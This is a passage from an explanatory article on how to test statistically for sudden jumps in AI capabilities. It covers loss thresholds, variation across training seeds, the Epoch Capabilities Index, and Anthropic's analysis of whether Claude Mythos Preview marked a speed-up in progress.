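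Some critics blame the gaps between model sizes for the apparent jumps. Google's PaLM, for example, came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and a curve that seems to jump might look smooth with more sizes in between. Wei accepts this but argues that a continuous curve can still stay flat up to some size, and nobody could predict the later rise from the flat part.

### Thresholds on continuous metrics

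The most systematic evidence for real thresholds comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and compared each model's scores with its loss instead of its size. On eight of the 12 datasets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which were MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese exam benchmark), and English and Chinese versions of a set of maths word problems, models stayed at the guessing level until their loss fell to about 2.2. Scores then climbed gradually. The threshold was about the same for models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters.

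The loss threshold of 2.2 doesn't correspond to a fixed model size, because a smaller model trained on more text can reach the same loss as a larger one. The number also isn't universal, since losses on different training texts aren't comparable.

To check whether the metric caused the threshold, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability that models gave to the right option, and the threshold remained. They didn't report this check for the maths problems, which they scored by exact match, so the metric could still explain the flat stretch in those results.

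They also dispute some of the evidence for smoothness. Schaeffer and colleagues had rescored Google's LaMDA models on four BIG-Bench tasks by the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the truth, and the jumps disappeared. Lower Brier scores are better, but a model could improve smoothly just by becoming less confident, without using the question at all. On a four-option test where each option is correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on A scores 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75.

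In the experiments by Du and colleagues, the Brier score improved early on but fell below 0.75 only after the threshold. They suspect that only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on the four tasks, although this depends on their assumption about how the published scores were scaled.

A Brier score of 0.75 is an imperfect null too, because an overconfident model can score worse than that and still be more accurate than chance. For example, a model that puts all its probability on one option and is right 40% of the time scores 1.2. In this case, accuracy on MMLU also stayed near 25% until the threshold, so overconfidence probably wasn't hiding much knowledge.

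Sharp changes can also occur within a single training run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* tracked the probability that models gave to the correct next token. Only one token is scored, so L is 1 and a jump can't come from having to get several tokens right. The probability stayed very small, then jumped between two saved versions of the model, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The researchers then copied certain attention patterns, which control what parts of the text a model draws on, from the later version into the earlier one. This recovered most of the improvement, so they had found at least part of what changed.

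*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. But part of its evidence concerns sudden changes during training, which don't show that abilities appear suddenly as models get bigger.

### One size, many training runs

A curve of scores against model size usually has one model at each size. But a developer who repeated the training with a different random seed, which sets the model's random starting values and the order of the data, might get a model with different abilities.

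Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, measured how much this matters by training small models hundreds of times. In one task, models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models at each size, varying either the number of layers or their width. In another task, models learned to count through short sequences and then had to count through longer ones, with 250 models at each size.

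At many sizes, the results formed two clusters. Some models had learned a method that worked on longer problems, and others failed almost completely. On the addition task, the share of models that succeeded and the average score generally rose gradually with model size. But the most common result jumped from failure to success once the successful cluster became the larger one. Someone who trained one model per size would probably have seen a jump too, though some seeds gave a nearly straight line.

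There was also a real threshold size, below which no model succeeded and just above which a few succeeded fully. For addition, the threshold was three layers when the researchers varied depth. A skill can therefore become possible at a size well below the one at which most models acquire it.

Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the worst token in each answer to check whether exact-match scoring had created the two clusters. The clusters remained.

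They found similar clusters in two other settings:

- **Multiple-choice questions.** They took a Qwen model with about 0.5 billion parameters, replaced part of its final layers with random values, and retrained it on news and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 10% MMLU questions, some copies scored near zero because they couldn't produce a valid answer, while the rest scored at least 25%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters reliably reached about 25% or more.
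- **English grammar.** Models turned statements into questions, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" Most three-layer models scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored zero because they had learned to move the first auxiliary verb instead of the main one.

The MMLU result is less impressive than it sounds, because 25% is the chance level. The experiment mainly shows that learning to answer in the right format can depend on luck. Most of the other models were tiny, and nobody has trained hundreds of copies of a frontier model, so the results may not carry over to frontier models. Still, they show that a jump in one series of models is weak evidence of a jump in what models of that size can learn. In a plain-language summary of *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* for ICML 2026, the researchers advise against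 trusting a single model to show what a given size can do.

A null baseline for sudden jumps is a distribution of scores across random seeds at each model size that changes gradually as models grow. Suppose models of five increasing sizes have a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% chance of learning a skill. Models that learn it score 90, and the others score zero. The average score then rises in equal steps from 9 to 81. But a developer who trains one model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing scores jump once from zero to 90 and stay there, at any of the four steps between sizes.

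With only one model per size, researchers can't even tell whether size made a difference. If models of two different sizes each have a 50% chance of learning a skill, the smaller one will fail and the larger one succeed a quarter of the time.

### Three nulls for one curve

Suppose a developer trains four models and gives each one 50 questions with ten-token answers. The three smallest score zero and the largest scores 30. The developer also measures how often the three smallest models get each token right, and extrapolates the trend in their loss to the size of the largest.

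| Parameters | Score out of 50 | Probability per token | Exact-match accuracy this predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 3 billion | 0 | 59% | 0.6% |
| 10 billion | 0 | 68% | 2% |
| 30 billion | 30 | 75% (from the trend) | 5% |

If the models improved smoothly and the exact-match metric created the jump, the largest model should get two or three answers right. It got 30, so the developer can reject this null, provided the trend is reliable. The developer then measures the model's probability of getting each token right and finds that it is 95%. This fits the exact-match score, since 0.95^10 is about 60%, and it means the jump is present on the smooth metric too.

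The three zeros are weak evidence that the smaller models lacked the ability. If the models had the accuracies in the table, all three would score zero about one time in four. When the developer gives each model 5,000 attempts, they succeed 5, 28 and 101 times, so the claim that they had no ability is false. But accuracy still rises steeply from 2% to 60%.

The developer trains four new models with different random seeds at each of the two largest sizes, leaving out the original pair because their scores prompted the test. If one of the four smaller models and two of the four larger ones learn the skill, the p-value for the hypothesis that size makes no difference is 50%, so the original jump could easily have been luck. If none of the smaller models and all of the larger ones learn it, the p-value is 1 in 70, the same as for a perfect sorting in Fisher's tea test.

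Even the second result would show only that the larger size improves the odds of learning the skill. If none of four models learns it, the true chance could still be as high as 53%, so the odds may have risen quite gradually. To distinguish a 30% chance at one size from a 50% chance at the next, with 80% power, the developer would need more than 70 models at each size. Hardly anyone could afford to train that many models with 30 billion parameters. A developer with one model per size can still claim, without any more training runs, that this particular model does much better than the smaller ones.

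## Testing for jumps between model generations

A new generation of models would score higher than the last even under steady progress, so the null for a jump is the score expected if progress had continued at its earlier rate. Researchers also use three simpler baselines, which test different claims.

### Previous models, people without AI, and experts

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview uses all three. The company announced the model in April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners. In one trial, biologists with PhDs had up to 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

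| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| People with Claude Opus 4.5 (an earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| People with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| People with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The group with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six people who had only the internet, which is evidence that the model helps. Comparing it with the groups that had older models tests whether it helps more than its predecessors. The Mythos Preview group averaged 2.3 fewer failures than the Opus 4.6 group, but only 1.3 fewer than the group with the older Opus 4.5. The gap with Opus 4.5 may be smaller because that group could spread the work over four days instead of three, or because averages of ten people are noisy.

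An older model's score also depends on how much effort researchers put into getting the best out of it. On a task that involved speeding up computer code, Anthropic reports a 399-fold speedup for Mythos Preview and a 190-fold speedup for Opus 4.6, both with a standard scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). With an experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold, which is higher than the newer model's standard result. Giving both models the standard scaffold is a fair way to compare them, but it understates what people could already do with the older one.

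Expert performance is a different kind of baseline. On a set of virology questions with images, experts averaged 22%, Opus 4.6 scored 48% and Mythos Preview scored 57%. Both models beat the experts, so the experts' score can't show whether Mythos Preview was a jump from Opus 4.6. An expert baseline also depends on who the experts are and how long they have. Anthropic compared its models with 57 people on another task, predicting how well biological sequences work and designing better ones. The people were told to spend at most two or three hours. Mythos Preview's average beat at least three-quarters of them on both parts of the task, but not the best. People with a week might have done much better.

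None of these baselines predicts what the next model would score if progress continued as usual. That takes a trend.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Single benchmarks make poor trends, because models soon get nearly every question right. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each test together. In a common version,

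probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty is right half the time. A model one unit better is right 73% of the time, and a model two units better 88%.

This lets researchers compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. If an old model was tested only on an easy benchmark and a new one only on a hard benchmark, researchers can use the scores of models tested on both to work out how much harder the second is. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

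The method becomes less reliable near the top of a test. A rise from 49% to 51% adds 0.08 units of ability, but a rise from 95% to 97% adds 0.53. A few ambiguous questions can therefore greatly change the ability estimate for a very strong model.

### One straight line or two

In its first analysis of whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI started with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept only the 17 that set a record on the index when they came out. It then compared a single straight line with two connected line segments, trying 5,000 dates for the bend.

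The best date was 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it, a slope ratio (the later rate divided by the earlier one) of about 1.85. Epoch repeated the analysis on many random resamples of the data, which gave 90% ranges of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

Searching for the best date makes researchers more likely to find a bend, even where there is none. Suppose 17 evenly spaced scores scatter randomly around a straight line. A researcher who tests for a bend at a date fixed in advance would wrongly find one 5% of the time. By a rough calculation, a researcher who tries every date except those near the ends and keeps the best would wrongly find one about 20% of the time. Epoch AI compared the lines using the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters but would still select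 the two-piece line about as often.

Epoch AI's bend probably withstands this objection. By the same rough calculation, its p-value is under 1% if we treat the date as fixed in advance, and about 4% if we account for the search for that date. The two-piece line also scored better than the straight line on the Akaike criterion in 90% of the resamples. But these results are evidence only against a straight line. Epoch AI acknowledged that it hadn't tried a smooth exponential curve, which would also fit better than a straight line if progress had been speeding up gradually.

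### Eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) filled this gap by comparing eight curves. One was a global linear trend, the null of steady progress. The other seven could bend or speed up:

- separate straight lines for reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before they answer) and other models
- a straight line with at most one automatically chosen break
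- a line with a logarithmic speed-up
- a quadratic curve
- a power law
- an exponential curve
- a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date

A flexible curve can always follow old data closely, so the researchers judged each curve by its predictions. They used expanding-window cross-validation, in which they fitted each curve to the early models only, predicted the later ones, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main measure was the typical error over the next six months, a horizon they chose in advance.

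They did this for four measures of ability. Besides the index, they used a maths index, an index based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML V2, and the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

On three of the four, the global linear trend predicted less well than the best alternative, which split reasoning models from the rest. Reasoning models had made a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast. Several smooth accelerating curves also predicted well, so the study gives good evidence of a speed-up but doesn't establish its exact shape. Epoch AI says its method for deciding which curves were close to the best is approximate and not a formal test.

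The split also relies on hindsight. Nobody could have fitted a separate line for reasoning models before the first ones came out in September 2024, so the split's success doesn't mean anyone could have forecast the change.

On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch suggests that this benchmark is unlike the tasks developers have recently trained for, since models get only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools. If so, the speed-up may be mostly limited to maths and programming, where computers can check answers and developers can train on the result. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test may have too little power to detect a speed-up.

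### Before and after reasoning models

By September 2026, Epoch AI was using the split as its standard description of the index. Record-setting reasoning models had improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the others.

| Epoch's analysis | Where progress changed | Points a year before | Points a year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data to December 2025 | April 2024, found by search | 8.3 | 15.5 |
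| Data to September 2026 | Between non-reasoning and reasoning models | 6 | 14 |

The later rates are similar in the two analyses, but the ratio rises from 1.85 to about 2.3 in the second because its earlier rate is lower. The first analysis began in 2021. The second began with GPT-4 in March 2023 and extended the slower trend line using non-reasoning models up to February 2025. An analyst can get a large speed-up by choosing a slow period as the baseline.

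Reasoning models could be the whole cause even though the first analysis puts the bend in April 2024, five months before the first of them came out, with a 90% range that ends in August. That analysis fits two lines that have to join, so it can't show a sudden step. On the September 2026 figures, two lines that don't have to join are 4.7 points apart on the day the first reasoning models came out, and the steeper one, extended backwards, meets the other in early February 2024. A joined line would therefore bend months before the release even if reasoning models caused the whole change.

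Epoch AI also gives a 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model, so the trend can serve as a null baseline. The interval accounts for uncertainty in each model's score and for the usual scatter of models around the trend line. For 9 April 2026, the trend was 159.6 and the interval ran from 156.7 to 164.2. A score of 162 that day would have been above trend but within the interval, while 166 would have been evidence of a jump.

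The width of the interval limits how quickly anyone could notice a change. If the rate suddenly doubled to 28 points a year, the typical record-setter would take about four months to reach the top of the interval, and even then only about half of new record-setters would score above it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic applied the same idea to its own models in the Mythos Preview system card. Its version of the index uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores aren't comparable with Epoch's. Anthropic kept only its own record-setting models, split the series at one of the three models before Mythos Preview, and divided the later slope by the earlier one.

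The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the split. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method, gives the slopes for two of the three:

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |

With the third breakpoint, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio was about 2. The earlier slope hardly changed, but the later one more than doubled when it was based on only two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

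One high score is enough to cause this. Suppose a developer releases a model every three months and each gains four points, except the newest, which gains eight. The rate of improvement after the break is twice the earlier rate if the break is placed at the previous model. The ratio falls to 1.5 if the break is one model earlier and a line is fitted through the last three models, and to 1.3 if it is one earlier still. The range of 1.86 to 4.3 therefore shows how much the ratio depends on where the break is placed, which the data don't determine, and it isn't a confidence interval.

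Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, because a different reasonable set could raise or lower Mythos Preview's score. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model, which makes its score less certain. The error bars come from refitting the index 100 times on random selections of 80% of the benchmarks. They show how much the score depends on individual benchmarks, but not whether most of Anthropic's benchmarks share a bias.

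Anthropic also ran a walk-forward check, refitting the whole index at each past release date with only the data available then. This is a good idea because if every new model looks like a break when it comes out and then settles back towards the line, Mythos Preview may do the same. But Anthropic doesn't give the results, and the check couldn't have been decisive. Anthropic later counted eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. If it takes three to draw a line, only five earlier models and Mythos Preview can be tested this way. If those six were similar, Mythos Preview would still have a one in six chance of showing the largest departure.

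There is fairly good evidence that Mythos Preview was above the earlier trend, but very weak evidence for any particular rate of progress since then. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the steeper slope will continue.

### Did AI cause the bend?

Anthropic measured the slope because, under its safety policy, a model crosses an important threshold if AI assistance roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic says the measurement "does not, on its own, tell us why" the slope changed, so a ratio above 2 would not be enough to show that a model had crossed the threshold.

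Rejecting "the same trend as before" leaves many explanations open, such as a larger model, better ideas from human researchers, more computing power or help from AI. It doesn't establish the favoured explanation, just as rejecting chance doesn't establish reasoning. Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that AI hadn't doubled the pace.

Human researchers made the advances. Anthropic interviewed the people involved, who said the AI models of the time hadn't helped them significantly. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least support publicly, because the research is secret. External reviewers saw more detail than the public, which has to trust Anthropic's account.

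The slope measures past progress, and any help from AI in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models. Anyone can check this argument, and it is a good reason not to credit Mythos Preview with its own improvement. But it doesn't rule out that earlier models caused the speed-up.

**Progress speeds up less than staff productivity.** In an Anthropic survey, technical staff estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. Progress also depends on computing power to test ideas, so Anthropic puts the overall speed-up below twofold. It estimates that doubling the rate of progress would require a productivity gain about ten times larger.

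The survey average is public, but the estimate used to convert it into progress isn't. One simple way to convert it is to raise the productivity gain to a power. If it takes a 40-fold gain to double progress, the power is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds progress up by 1.3 times. If the power were 0.5, a fourfold gain would double it. The survey also has a different baseline from the earlier trend, because staff compared Mythos Preview with no AI, whereas the trend already includes whatever help they had from older models.

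In Mythos Preview's first weeks, staff credited it with several major research contributions. When Anthropic followed up, it found that either the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or the model had carried out a human's plan. Anthropic admits some selection bias, since it followed up only the positive claims, and it doesn't describe the cases in enough detail for outsiders to judge them.

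So the public can fully check only the second reason, and can partly check the third. Anthropic's conclusion may well be right, but most of the public evidence for it comes from Anthropic's own statements. The company also says it based its decision mainly on daily experience with the model, which didn't seem close to replacing its researchers.

Anthropic thinks the trend is more useful for ruling out a speed-up from AI than for showing one. If progress hasn't sped up, Anthropic can be reasonably sure that AI hasn't accelerated it. This is a sensible screening test, but it has two weaknesses. A slowdown elsewhere, such as in the growth of computing power, could cancel out a speed-up from AI. And a test on a short, noisy series can easily miss a doubling, so to rule out a speed-up, Anthropic would need to test and reject a reversed null, such as "the pace has doubled".

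### The models after Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview and, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026), publicly acknowledged that Opus 4.7 was the weaker model. In the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic fitted a straight line to the scores of its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the line, a level the line would reach roughly five months later. Opus 4.7 was only about 1.0 point above it, which Anthropic considered within the error bars.

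This counts against the idea that all of Anthropic's models had moved onto a faster trend. It is only weak evidence about whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research, because staff had been using it for only about seven weeks when Opus 4.7 came out. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi thinks Mythos Preview was above the line because it was a larger model. That would explain both results, but outsiders can't test it without knowing the models' sizes.

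The slope ratio counts only models that set a record, so it excludes Opus 4.7. If Opus 4.6 were exactly on the line, the slope through Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview would be about 3.6 times the old slope. Including Opus 4.7 would lower that to about 2.2 times.

Later Opus models raise the same problem. Anthropic (2026) concluded in its May system card that Claude Opus 4.8 didn't advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 judges that model no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which came out in June. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi reads Anthropic's index as supporting this. A trend based only on record-setting models would probably leave out all three Opus models, even though they are good evidence of how fast that line is improving.

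Epoch AI's public scores allow a partial check on Anthropic's, since they include Fable 5 but not Mythos Preview. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Opus 4.8, eight Anthropic reasoning models each set a new company record. A straight line through their scores rises by 14 points a year and predicts about 158.0 for Fable 5, which scored 162.5. The p-value for a gap that large is about 3%, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because a model that stands out in the table, as Fable 5 does, is more likely to be tested. Opus 5 was 1.9 points above the same line, well within the usual scatter.

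Fable 5 was only half a point above the industry's trend. Anthropic had been behind the record-setters, with Opus 4.8 almost four points below that trend in May, and it caught up with Fable 5. The result was therefore a jump for Anthropic but not for the industry, and a claim that "AI has jumped" needs to be tested against the industry's trend.

### Records, gaps and release dates

Record-setting models suit the question of what the best AI can do, but their scores tend to be too high because each is the highest of several noisy scores. The same bias affects the best score from many prompts. Suppose ten models are equally good and their measured scores vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest score will be about 2.3 points above the models' true level on average, which equals two months of progress at 14 points a year. If developers start releasing more models, the record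 will rise faster for a while even if the models are no better.

Fitting a trend only to record-setting models can also hide a slowdown, because a gap between the trend and the current record doesn't affect the fit until a new model breaks the record. When Epoch AI took its data on 1 September 2026, Fable 5 had held the record for 12 weeks. The trend had meanwhile risen to about 165.2, almost three points above the record.

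To address this, Epoch AI's April study prepared the data in four ways. One version used only models that set a new record, and another used the main numbered releases from three large developers. A third carried the best score forward each day so that long gaps between records counted. The fourth drew a straight line from each record to the next so that frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress. The main conclusions held for all four.

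The size of the jump also depends on which date is used for the model. Anthropic staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Using that date would put the model about 7.4 points above the line instead of 5.8, but it would be reasonable only if every other model in the series were also dated from its first internal use.

### The scale of the axis

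Whether progress looks steady or accelerating also depends on the scale used to plot it. METR's time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so they form a steepening curve on a linear scale and a fairly straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same space.

Whether a new model looks like a jump can depend on the trend it is compared with, as the time horizons in Epoch AI's data show. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes in December 2024, and its o3 had one of 91 minutes the following April. On a linear trend, with the same number of minutes added each month, the horizon would reach about 188 minutes by the end of November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 came out. On an exponential trend, with the horizon multiplying at the same rate, it would reach about 436. Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 289 minutes, far above the linear projection and far below the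 exponential one. The error bar ran from 109 to 1,225 minutes, which includes both projections, so the estimate doesn't rule out either trend.

The logarithmic scale makes more sense here because going from a one-minute task to a two-hour task is a much bigger change than going from 20 hours to 22, although both add about two hours. On that scale, Epoch AI still finds that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% from October 2024. This is a stronger claim than exponential growth because it means that the horizons began doubling faster.

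The capabilities index behaves much like a logarithmic scale. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, it rose by 24 points while the time horizon doubled almost five times, or about five points per doubling. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch, converts Anthropic's index into time horizons in a similar way. If a point on Anthropic's index equaled a point on Epoch's, Mythos Preview's score of 5.8 points above trend would mean it could complete tasks slightly more than twice as long as the trend predicted.

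People could describe that excess as a 4% rise on a score of about 150 or as a doubling, depending on whether they want it to look small or large. The percentage is meaningless because the index has no natural zero, and Epoch could have set GPT-5 at 1,150 instead of 150. The doubling refers to something people can observe, but it comes from a conversion based on older models and on METR's particular tasks. A developer who plans to claim that progress has sped up should therefore name the scale, the breakpoint and the models that will count before the new model's results come in.
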